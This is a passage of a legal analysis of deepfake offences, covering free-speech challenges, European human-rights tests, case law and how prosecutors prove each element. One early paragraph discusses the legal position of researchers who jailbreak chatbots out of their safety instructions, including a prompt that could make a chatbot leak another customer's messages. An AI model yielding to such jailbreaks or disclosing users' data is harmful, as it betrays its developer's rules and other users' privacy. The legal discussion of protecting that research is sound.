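A defence of this kind makes purpose and harm relevant to a per se offence, but only as grounds for excusing the defendant. Section 1 currently does not require prosecutors to disprove good intentions. With such a defence, a hacker could claim to have been testing the system's security. Conditions like Portugal's make that claim easy to check, because a genuine researcher, unlike a malicious hacker, will have sent the company a report.

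It is less clear how these rules apply to research on AI models. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar consider the legal position of people who test chatbots by trying to talk them out of their safety instructions. The paper follows a call by 23 AI experts for legal protection for such work. Under *Van Buren*, a user who persuades a chatbot to write something its developer has forbidden has probably not accessed anything off limits to him, since the developer invited him to type whatever he liked. If the same trick makes the chatbot reveal another customer's messages, he has obtained information that was off limits. But he may not know which will happen before he submits the prompt.

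## Testing an outright ban for overbreadth

A per se offence does not require proof of purpose or harm, so whether it spares harmless people depends almost entirely on how the drafter describes the banned act. If the description covers harmless or legally protected conduct, the law is overbroad. American courts can strike down an overbroad speech law even if the state could have punished the defendant under a narrower one. European judges more often ask whether punishing the particular defendant was necessary.

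### The American test in five steps

Suppose an American state made it a crime to create or share a realistic fake nude of an adult without their consent, whatever the motive. The first person charged would argue that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The court would begin by asking whether the law restricts speech. Pictures count as speech even when made without a camera. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show children, which covered computer-generated pictures and films with young-looking adult actors. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers, but the Court replied that making them involved no crime and no victim, and that the prospect of later crimes did not justify suppressing them. The law also covered possession, and the Court still treated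 it as a speech law, which weakens any argument a state could make that a man who makes a picture for himself is not communicating with anyone.

Next, the court would check whether the speech belongs to one of the few categories the First Amendment does not protect, such as obscenity, defamation, fraud, true threats and sexual images of real children. A fake nude fits none of them neatly, since nudity alone is not obscene and an openly labelled fake may not be defamatory. The Supreme Court refuses to create new categories just because a kind of speech does more harm than good. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) concludes that the existing exceptions do not comfortably cover AI-generated pornography or political misinformation.

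Even within an unprotected category of speech, the state may have to prove fault. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court required proof that he was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others might take the messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway. If a state defends its deepfake ban by comparing fake nudes to threats, a court may also require proof that the defendant was reckless about consent. The English test, under which a defendant can be convicted despite a sincere but unreasonable belief in consent, might then require too little proof of fault.

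If the speech is protected, the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on fake nudes is probably content-based, because a police officer has to look at what a picture shows to know whether the ban covers it.

A content-based law normally has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. In *United States v. Alvarez*, six justices struck down a law against false claims to military medals. Four of them applied strict scrutiny and thought the government could instead publish a database of medal winners and let other people expose the liars, while the other two applied a milder test. The comparison favours the deepfake ban. Checking a list can discredit a false claim to a medal, but exposing a fake nude does not help the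 woman much, because it can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake.

The last step is to test the ban for overbreadth. Robert Stevens sold dogfight videos, which Congress had banned along with other depictions of animal cruelty. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it covered depictions of any illegal wounding or killing of an animal. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so selling a hunting magazine there could have been a crime. The Court did not have to decide whether Congress could ban dogfight videos alone. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it stressed that a law is overbroad only if its unconstitutional applications are realistic and substantially out of proportion to its constitutional ones.

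This last requirement makes a narrow law hard to challenge before anyone has enforced it. In July 2026 xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification services. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that the ban had substantial constitutional applications and that xAI had not shown that any unconstitutional ones outweighed them. The judge refused a temporary order in July and a longer injunction in September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that he thought xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared irreparable harm. *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the state can issue fines while the lawsuit continues.

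### What courts did with laws on real images

The closest precedents for a deepfake ban concern real intimate images. Four state courts of last resort upheld laws on such images, although the laws differed in how they treated purpose and harm.

Vermont's law required intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown. In *State v. VanBuren*, the defendant found a woman's nude photographs in a man's Facebook account and posted them publicly. The Vermont Supreme Court upheld the law under strict scrutiny. It dismissed the charge, not over the defendant's motive, but because prosecutors had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep her pictures private.

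The Illinois law did not require a harmful purpose. Bethany Austin had found messages from a neighbour to her fiancé, including nude pictures, on an account the couple shared. After he told relatives that the break-up was Austin's fault, she sent them the messages and pictures. A malice requirement might well have protected her. The Illinois Supreme Court, with two justices dissenting, treated the law as a privacy rule rather than a ban on a message. It therefore applied a milder test than strict scrutiny and upheld the law.

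In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man used his former girlfriend's passwords to get a sexual video of her and sent it to dozens of people. A Minnesota appeals court struck down the state's law, partly because it did not require an intent to harm. The Minnesota Supreme Court reinstated it under strict scrutiny, holding that its other elements and exemptions made it narrow enough.

The Texas law in *Ex parte Jones* (2021) required actual harm but no harmful purpose. A lower court had worried about someone who forwards a nude picture without knowing that the person in it expected privacy. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals read the law to require awareness of those circumstances and upheld it. The harm requirement alone would not have protected someone who forwarded the picture unknowingly, because the victim can suffer just as much.

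These decisions answer part of Mei's complaint that free-speech doctrine has become a general veto on regulation. A state may ban even protected speech if the ban is narrow and the state has a good reason for it.

#### Whether the reasoning covers fabricated images

All four laws protected a reasonable expectation of privacy, but the courts' reasoning about privacy does not apply to a fake, which reveals nothing private. Courts could still rely on what they said about humiliation, consent and the low public value of the images, because that applies to convincing fakes too.

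Cases about altered pictures of children offer a better starting point. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court noted that images combining a real child's face with another body affect a real child's interests, but it did not rule on them. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014) and *United States v. Mecham* (2020), federal appeals courts upheld convictions for such images, mainly because of the harm to the child whose face was used. An adult's reputation and dignity can suffer in the same way, although courts give more weight to protecting children.

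*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) supports the opposite conclusion. The Supreme Court held that a famous preacher could not recover damages for his distress over a magazine's mock advertisement in which he described having sex with his mother. But no reasonable reader took the advertisement as fact, and it included no fake photograph of the act. A ban on *sharing* realistic fake nudes would probably survive in most American courts even without a purpose element. A ban on *making* them in private is less secure, because much of the humiliation these courts described comes from other people seeing the picture.

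### Obscene images kept at home

Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, used the image model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual pictures of children who do not exist and sent some to a 15-year-old boy. They charged him under a law Congress passed after *Ashcroft* that covers obscene images even if no real child appears in them. In February 2025 the judge in *United States v. Anderegg* dismissed the possession charge but let the production and distribution charges go ahead.

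The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. The Court later made an exception for child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), because possessing it supports a market in which real children are abused. The judge thought this reason did not apply to images of imaginary children. The ruling covers only private possession in the home and does not bind other courts. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin.

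The man who makes a fake nude of his colleague would also rely on *Stanley*, but his picture shows a real person, so the reason for the exception in *Osborne* partly applies to him. The charge that the judge allowed also matters, because if *Stanley* protects keeping an obscene picture but not producing it, an American legislature is safer copying England's creation offence than South Korea's ban on possession and viewing.

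### Election deepfakes

Bans on election deepfakes have fared far worse than bans on sharing intimate images. California's AB 2839, enacted in September 2024, covered realistic fake audio and video of candidates that was "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as Mr Reagan, sued the day the governor signed it. He had made a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs.

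AB 2839 was not a per se ban, because it required likely harm and, as Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes, knowing distribution "with malice", which here meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The harm element made the law easier to attack, because a fake that damaged a candidate was illegal while one that flattered the same candidate was not. Mendez treated this as viewpoint discrimination and held that a law with this fault fails even if it is not overbroad.

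The same element made the law vague, because the maker of a video could not know in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might repel some voters and attract others. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video.

California compared AB 2839 to fraud and defamation law, but Mendez found that it went well beyond both. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and defamation law lets the person harmed sue. AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue, even over a repost. It exempted parody only if it carried a label. Mendez wrote that such a label "would kill the joke", and on many videos it would have had to fill the whole screen.

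Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, and he suggested narrower laws. California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation. It could also limit the right to sue to candidates who suffered harm. A ban on false voting information might well cover Steve Kramer's robocall, which implied that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November, but it would not cover a fake confession by a candidate released the night before polling day. Under Mendez's approach, that candidate would have to rely on defamation law, fact-checkers and rebuttal, which may come too late to affect the result.

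The injunction protects only the three plaintiffs. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, lists briefs up to March 2026 but no decision. Those briefs concern a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck down that law in August 2025. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF to California* (2026) also describes the case on appeal as a dispute about the platform law, so the appeal may not lead to a ruling on AB 2839.

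#### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in certain periods before an election, if the person sharing it knows or should know that it is a deepfake and intends to injure a candidate or "influence the result of an election". The intent requirement excludes almost nobody, because nearly everyone who posts about a candidate before an election hopes to influence the result.

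Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video without its parody label. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) held that the law does not cover labelled parodies, because no reasonable person would take them as fact, so Kohls had no reason to fear it. Franson did, since a governor and a senator had apparently believed the video was realistic. But she had waited more than 16 months to seek an injunction against a law she had voted for, and the court refused her one without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

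The appeals court declined to rehear the case, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit by the social media company X. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge in X's lawsuit rejected the company's argument that a federal law on platform liability overrides Minnesota's law, but did not address free speech. The ban therefore remains in force, though no court has approved it.

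A later ruling suggests that an outright ban is at some risk of being struck down. In August 2026, Stras (2026), writing for other judges of the same appeals court, rejected the view that Minnesota could criminalise a group's claim that certain felons cannot vote. That claim was about voting rules, where Mendez thought a ban might be easier to defend. But it expressed a belief about what the law is, which is easier to protect than a fake recording that gives the wrong election date.

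Hawaii's law covered people who distributed deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held the law unconstitutional in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* because it discriminated by content and speaker. Calvert welcomed the decision in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) as a victory for satire over an excessively broad law. In September, a federal judge in Montana blocked that state's law as well, but only for the people who had sued.

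These laws failed even though they required proof of fault or likely harm, while intimate-image laws in Illinois and Minnesota survived without requiring proof of a harmful purpose. The subject of the speech seems to matter more than whether the offence is per se or harm-based. Legislatures elsewhere are also moving towards narrower subjects. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws and policies on online misinformation, excluding those of American states. It found that older measures often banned "false information" in general, while newer ones more often target particular harms such as election interference and intimate images.

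### The European tests

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows only restrictions that are clear enough for people to foresee what they forbid, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and are "necessary in a democratic society". Necessity includes proportionality, so judges consider what the person in the case said, whom it affected and how severe the penalty was. They do not normally strike down a law because it might be unfair to somebody else.

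A per se offence often does well on the foreseeability test, since people can tell more easily whether a woman agreed to a picture than whether it will harm her. Section 66E would probably pass even though its reasonable-excuse defence is vague, because the European Court of Human Rights accepts that laws need some flexible terms.

The European Court has protected satire that resembles a deepfake. *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a painting that put newspaper photographs of public figures' heads on naked bodies in sexual poses. Austrian courts had banned a gallery from showing it after a politician complained. The Court found the ban disproportionate, by four votes to three, because the painting was obviously satirical. Section 66E would not cover the same picture, since painted bodies do not look like a photograph. An artist who made a realistic version with AI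 would have to rely on the defence.

The European Court of Human Rights also considers the severity of the penalty. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer had received a five-year suspended sentence for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that a presidential candidate was dead. The Court found a violation of Article 10, partly because he had not made the forgery and partly because the sentence was so severe. A European legislature can therefore make a broad offence easier to defend by limiting the punishment. Limiting the punishment helps much less in defending an American law that covers too much protected speech.

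European states also have a duty under Article 8 to protect private life. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man hid a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. Swedish courts acquitted him because no offence covered what he did, and she received no compensation. The European Court held that Sweden had failed her because neither its criminal nor its civil law gave her a remedy. A victim of an intimate deepfake could make a similar argument against a European state with no law on the subject, but she would have no comparable claim under American constitutional law.

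### Teenagers, journalists and evidence

The people police catch are often teenagers. In December 2023, police in Florida arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, on felony charges over AI-generated nudes of classmates. In 2024, a youth court in Badajoz, Spain, gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation and classes on equality and responsible use of technology for making and sharing fake nudes of girls at their schools.

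These children did real harm, so convicting them is not overbreadth in the strict sense. The response may still be excessive, especially if a law written for adults imposes a long sentence or sex offender registration. A legislature can address this by setting lower penalties for children and sending most of them to programmes like the one in Badajoz. Requiring proof of a harmful purpose would be a poor substitute, because it would excuse a 13-year-old boy who thought he was joking and still convict one who meant to be cruel.

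A ban is more likely to be overbroad when it covers people who handle an image to stop the abuse. A girl who sends a fake nude of herself to a friend to ask what to do has distributed it. So has a pupil who forwards it to a teacher, or a researcher who passes it to the police. If the girl is under 18, her consent is usually no defence under child-image laws. Journalists face a similar problem when they need to show an editor or a lawyer what a website is selling. A short exception for reporting and evidence would protect all of them and excuse very few abusers.

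### Narrowing a ban in four steps

Suppose a drafter starts with: "It is an offence to publish an AI-generated likeness of a person without consent." That offence would cover a newspaper's AI cartoon of the prime minister, a museum's talking Napoleon, and a family's animated portrait of a dead grandmother, who can no longer consent. US courts would almost certainly strike it down, and European judges would find many convictions under it unnecessary. Each change in the table narrows the version before it.

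| Change to the wording | What it saves | What abuse escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only images and recordings that look or sound authentic | Cartoons, paintings and obvious caricatures | Sexual drawings and crude fakes of a real woman |
| Cover only images of a living, identifiable adult who appears nude or in a sexual act | Most political satire, biographical films and news illustrations | A fake racist recording of a head teacher, or a politician's cloned voice misleading voters |
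| Require knowledge or recklessness about lack of consent | Someone who reposts what appears to be a performer's own work | A man who carelessly assumes that the woman would not mind |
| Exempt reporting of abuse, evidence for legal proceedings and journalism in the public interest | Victims seeking help, teachers, researchers and reporters | Someone who spreads the picture while pretending to warn people about it |

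Limiting the offence to intimate images protects it most from an overbreadth challenge, because it excludes nearly all political speech. It also leaves the most abuse outside the offence, though fraud, defamation and election law cover some of that. Separate laws would still cover images of children. The narrower offence should depend on the picture alone, because a deception test like the one in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* may excuse a realistic fake nude that is labelled as fake.

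The recklessness requirement is the most debatable change. It makes the law safer from a First Amendment challenge after *Counterman*, but a European legislature is not bound by the First Amendment and could keep the English rule that a belief in consent must be reasonable. Also requiring intent to cause distress would bring back the gaps in England's repealed revenge porn law.

### Trusting prosecutors to leave harmless people alone

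A legislature could also keep the broad wording and rely on prosecutors not to charge harmless people. English prosecutors must consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest as well as whether they have enough evidence. Police in England and Wales can record that a child shared a nude image but decide that formal action is not in the public interest. This flexibility is useful because no drafter can foresee every harmless case.

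The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Stevens*, where the government had promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court would not uphold an unconstitutional law "merely because the Government promised to use it responsibly". A later government can break the promise, and a cautious publisher may stay silent rather than rely on it.

In the meantime, speakers can face months of investigation in an election year, as one political committee did in Montana. The committee, Accountability in State Government, sent out leaflets with AI-altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags or pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Three candidates complained, and the state's election regulator began to investigate in April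 2026. Nearly four months later, on the eve of a court hearing in August, he decided that the leaflets were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, as the institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) reports. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that the judge refused to treat the promised dismissal as the end of the case. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026) reported that the committee could go on using AI-generated advertisements in that year's election.

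Published guidance makes discretion more predictable. In *R (Purdy) v DPP* (2009), the House of Lords ordered England's chief prosecutor to publish the factors for deciding whether to charge someone who helped a relative travel abroad for an assisted suicide. Similar guidance on deepfakes could help a teacher or researcher know what to expect, but would not give them a defence if a prosecutor charged them anyway. Discretion is better suited to deciding how to treat a 14-year-old who has plainly committed the offence than to deciding whether a satirist has committed it.

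## Proving each element in court

A prosecutor who charges someone over a deepfake has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Legislators usually write AI-specific offences to fill gaps in older law, but the new offences can give the prosecutor something extra to prove, as New Hampshire's deepfake felony does. In September 2026, a jury acquitted the first person tried for that felony.

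### The trial of Jaxen Cole

Jaxen Cole, who is known on social media for motorcycle stunts, was at the police station in Laconia, New Hampshire, on 14 February 2025, apparently because police had arrested him for disobeying an officer. The Laconia Daily Sun describes a video that appeared on his Instagram account that day, with footage from Officer John Skehan's body camera. Skehan asks Cole whether he had a reason for "taking off" up a hill, then appears to praise him, telling him that he is "obviously the best at what you do" and that a clip of him riding through snow "had me dying laughing". The caption asked whether the officer would be Cole's valentine. Prosecutors alleged that Cole had digitally manipulated the officer's voice, and charged him with two felonies.

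The New Hampshire General Court's statute *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* has been in force since January 2025. It covers anyone who knowingly creates, distributes or presents a deepfake of an identifiable person for the purpose of "embarrassing, harassing, entrapping, defaming, extorting" or otherwise causing financial or reputational harm. The prosecutor does not have to prove that harm followed, and the offence does not mention consent. If the deepfake leads to the arrest of the person it shows, its maker commits a separate felony and has to pay that person's legal costs.

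This law defines a deepfake as a recording of a person whose face, body or voice someone has "digitally altered" so that the person appears to say or do something they never did. The definition does not require AI, which the statute mentions only in an exclusion for works that depend substantially on a performer's skill at impersonating someone "without reliance on artificial intelligence". The same paragraph excludes satire and parody. The prosecutor therefore normally has to prove that the recording was altered, but not that AI was used. If Cole had dubbed the footage with a friend's impression of the officer, however, he could have relied on the exclusion, and the prosecutor would have needed evidence of AI to rebut him.

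Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, told The Laconia Daily Sun before the trial that the video was "clearly protected as satire or parody" and that legislators had not meant the law to cover it. Cole turned down a plea offer. The prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, accused him of humiliating and harassing an officer "for likes on social media". The jury acquitted him on both counts, as Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

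The reason for the acquittal is not established. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) presented it as an example of how hard it has become to prove that content is AI-generated. That difficulty may have troubled the jurors, but alteration looks like one of the easier elements to prove in this case. The police had the original recording, so a prosecutor could play the two versions one after the other, however realistic the fake was, to show the alteration.

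Purpose looks harder to prove. The invented words flattered Cole rather than insulting the officer. A policeman would probably be embarrassed to appear starstruck by a man he was questioning, but a performer who wants likes may only be trying to look good or get a laugh. Smeaton's remark suggested that motive, although someone who wants likes can also want to humiliate another person. Even jurors convinced that Cole meant to embarrass the officer could have decided that the video was a parody. Intent and parody are therefore more plausible explanations than a failure to prove that AI was used, but this is a guess based on what each side said before the trial.

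The acquittal does not prevent the officer from suing. The New Hampshire General Court's *New Hampshire HB 1432 (Deepfakes)*, which created the offence, also created a private claim, and a civil claimant needs to prove a case only on the balance of probabilities.

Two convictions from the same year help show which parts of the New Hampshire law matter. In May 2026, a Connecticut jury convicted Joseph Thompson of inciting injury and threatening after he posted a photograph of a police officer altered to include a tombstone and the words "R.I.P.", according to the Bridgeport Judicial District State's Attorney's *Jury Convicts Bridgeport Man of Inciting Violence, Threatening Charges* (2026). Neither crime has digital alteration as an element, so disputing how he had edited the picture would not have helped Thompson.

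The other conviction suggests that a purpose element need not prevent a conviction. New Hampshire Public Radio's *NH Rep. Bryan Morse convicted of sharing private sexual images without consent* (2026) reports that a jury convicted the state legislator after a four-day trial in November. Each count is a class B felony, the same grade as Cole's charges, with a maximum sentence of three and a half to seven years. According to WFEA's *State lawmaker convicted on “Revenge Porn” charges to be sentenced this spring*, he posted a woman's private sexual images on Reddit to harass her. Hostility is much easier to infer from that than from a video of a friendly policeman.

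*Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025) reports that a superior court jury acquitted Steve Kramer, who arranged the calls. Cole was tried in the same county, but two trials are too few to support any conclusion about local juries, and Kramer's jury was considering older election offences with different elements.

### How the elements differ between laws

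The table shows what a prosecutor has to prove under five of the laws already described. The column for the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers adult victims only.

| Element | England, section 66E (creating) | England, section 66B(2) (sharing to distress) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | New Hampshire felony | Italy, article 612-quater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant did the act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
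| The item is fake | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and made with AI |
| It shows a real person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That person did not consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful purpose | No | Yes | Yes, unless harm is proved | Yes | No |
| Actual harm | No | No | Yes, unless purpose is proved | No | Yes |

Italy's deepfake offence requires proof that the fake was made with AI, so a court must acquit a defendant who may have used an ordinary photo editor.

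### Who made or posted the item

Police usually start with an account name. The platform's records may link the account to an email address and an internet connection, and the internet provider can identify the household that pays for that connection. To link the account to one person in the household, investigators normally need a confession, a witness or a device.

James Strahler, the first person convicted under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, was comparatively easy to find because he kept contacting his victims. According to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, one woman reported threatening messages, Strahler admitted sending them, and police then found other victims through his phone. Investigators don't have that kind of lead when a man posts deepfakes for strangers and never contacts the victims.

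IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several British police investigations into intimate images made by the chatbot Grok stalled because officers could not identify suspects, pursue people overseas, or obtain information from X, the platform that hosts Grok. None of these difficulties concerned motive or harm, so a broader offence would not have removed them.

A low maximum sentence can make evidence harder to get. Since October 2022, an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British authorities order data directly from American companies, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. The English offences of creating and sharing intimate deepfakes have lower maximums, so police investigating them have to ask the company to disclose account details voluntarily or send a slower request through the two governments.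 The offence of supplying a nudification tool qualifies because its maximum is three years. It is unclear whether this limit delayed any of the Grok cases, but a legislature that accepts a lower maximum sentence in return for an offence that is easier to prove should check which investigative powers it is giving up.

#### Creating a picture or merely keeping it

In England, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult is a crime, but possessing one is not. Finding the file on a man's laptop does not show that he made it, and he can offer the defence that he downloaded it from a forum. To rebut this, a prosecutor would look for the clothed photograph used as the source, the typed instructions, payments to a nudification service, and browser history that matches the time the picture appeared.

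Some AI companies put watermarks in the images their models produce. Mai and colleagues explain that a watermark on a seized picture shows which model made it and, combined with other clues, can help separate creation from possession. The other clues are essential because the suspect might have downloaded a watermarked picture that someone else made. If the mark points to a service where he had an account, his story about the forum looks weak.

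Researchers are also trying to give models fingerprints, compact signatures that would let an investigator recognise a model or link an altered version to its parent. According to Mai and colleagues, the methods are at an early stage and nobody has studied their reliability at scale. For now, fingerprints are more useful for guiding an investigation than as evidence at trial.

Ordinary computer evidence can be enough to convict. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, took about 50 minutes to convict a man named Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images. The U.S. Department of Justice says data from the obscene images showed that he had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as children. He also had real abuse images and a history of searching for them, so the jury did not have to rely on the image data alone.

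In England, the distinction between making and keeping sexual images of children rarely matters, because the courts have long held that a person "makes" an indecent image by knowingly downloading it. South Korea avoids the problem for images of adults as well, because possession is a crime there.

### Whether the item is fake

The best evidence that a picture is fake usually comes from outside the picture. The victim can testify that she never posed for it or that she was abroad on the date in the caption. If police find the holiday photograph from which the picture was made, the jury can see that the face, light and angle are identical and only the clothes have been removed. In Cole's case, the original body-camera recording could serve the same purpose.

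The hardest cases to prove have no original image and no device. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Michigan Public that it is "incredibly, incredibly difficult" to know which service somebody used without access to their devices or browser history. Detection software can assess the picture itself, but jurors cannot tell from a score of 87 per cent how often the program is wrong about similar pictures. An expert has to explain the error rate, which may be unknown for a model released last month.

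A prosecutor under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* must prove both that a picture is forged and that a reasonable person could not tell. These requirements are compatible because the victim's testimony and the files can show the forgery, while the realism test concerns only how the picture looks. But the more a prosecutor relies on visible flaws to prove the forgery, the harder it becomes to satisfy the realism test.

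A drafter can avoid most of this by covering real and fake pictures in the same terms, as the English sharing offence does. A man who has posted a sexual picture of his former girlfriend then cannot escape conviction by raising doubt about whether it is genuine. The English creation offence applies only to a "purported" image, so if the picture turns out to be a real photograph taken secretly, prosecutors need a different charge, such as voyeurism.

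#### Rules for machine-made and allegedly faked evidence

Courts must also decide what evidence the jury may see. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A prosecutor can meet this standard with a deepfake even if the events in it never happened, because the prosecutor claims only that it is the video the defendant posted. A witness who saw the post can therefore authenticate it.

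The rest of the evidence is harder to authenticate, because a defendant may say that somebody faked the screenshot of his account or the voice message in which he boasted about the picture. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted an addition to Rule 901 for this situation. A party alleging an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support the claim. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee kept this draft in reserve and did not publish it for comment.

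It did publish a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. The rule covers evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced, such as the score from a deepfake detector. A party offering such output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the reliability tests that apply to experts, including sufficient data and a reliable method. Neither proposal was in force in December 2026, and under the normal timetable Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027. Some states have acted sooner. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that the evidence they offer is authentic.

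Rule 707 would help a defendant when nobody in court can explain the detector used as evidence. A prosecutor with no better evidence than the detector would gain little from the rule and would have to hire an expert.

Openly AI-made material can cause problems too. In Arizona, the sister of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in 2021, created an AI avatar of him to address the judge at his killer's sentencing. An appeals court later threw out the sentence (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). The court said the video carried "undue emotional weight" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). Everyone knew the video was AI-made, so an authenticity test would not have excluded it. Prosecutors who plan to show a court how a deepfake affected its victim would be safer using the victim's own words.

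### Who the picture shows and whether she agreed

Identity is often easy to prove, because the person depicted recognises her own face, her name is in the caption, or her social media photographs are in the same folder as the image. Most targets may also be people the maker knows. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the message board 4chan in which non-celebrities made up 55.8 per cent of nudification targets, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier work.

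Proving that a picture shows a particular person is harder when the picture is entirely synthetic. A face swap uses a real person's face, but an image model can produce a face that merely resembles somebody. The law does not specify how close the resemblance must be, which features matter, or whether a software match counts if human viewers disagree with it. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six systems for generating synthetic faces. For every system, software matched some of the faces to real people in the training data, but human checkers disagreed about some of the matches, and in others no face was visible. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a picture shows a particular person.

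Investigators can identify people in real photographs by tattoos, skin marks or the veins in their hands. It is unclear how well this works on synthetic pictures, since a model given only a woman's face generates the rest of her body. A tattoo copied accurately from a beach photograph would be good evidence of identity, but an unfamiliar mole on a generated body would neither confirm nor rule out that the picture shows her.

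If nobody can identify the woman, the prosecutor usually cannot prove lack of consent. If police do find her, a short statement that she never agreed is often enough. English courts can accept a written statement if the defence does not object, so a case with 40 victims need not bring all 40 to court. Proof is harder when she and the defendant were once a couple and he produces a message in which she joked about such pictures. The jury must then decide what she meant and, in England, also whether his belief in her consent was reasonable. Consent is not an element of the New Hampshire offence, so this argument does not arise there, but the prosecutor must prove the defendant's purpose instead.

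### Purpose and harm

Defendants rarely confess their purpose, so prosecutors infer it from captions, messages, the choice of recipients and what happened just before. If a man sends a deepfake of a woman to her employer the day after she leaves him, his purpose is clear. It may not be clear if he keeps the same picture in a private folder, and Cole's video shows how ambiguous the purpose of even a public post can be.

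Harm is difficult to prove for a different reason. A victim can usually prove that she suffered, but not always that the defendant caused it. The rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued the blogger Milagro Cooper for, among other things, promoting a sexual deepfake. According to WSVN's *Jury finds blogger liable in Megan Thee Stallion defamation trial in Miami*, she testified that she lost brand deals because of the video, including contracts worth more than $1 million each. CBS News' *Jurors rule in favor of Megan Thee Stallion* reports that the jury found Cooper liable and ordered her to pay $75,000.

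An award so far below the claimed losses suggests that the jurors did not blame Cooper for all of them, though damages can be low for many reasons. Other people had also attacked the plaintiff online, and a company that drops a celebrity seldom says which post prompted its decision. Few victims have contracts that show what their reputation is worth. An ordinary woman would more likely rely on medical notes, an absence from work and what her colleagues noticed, and the defence could then ask to explore any other problems in her life.

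### Time limits in England

A prosecutor with all this evidence may still be too late to bring charges. The basic offence of sharing an intimate image originally had a six-month time limit, while the more serious sharing offences have none because the Crown Court can try them.

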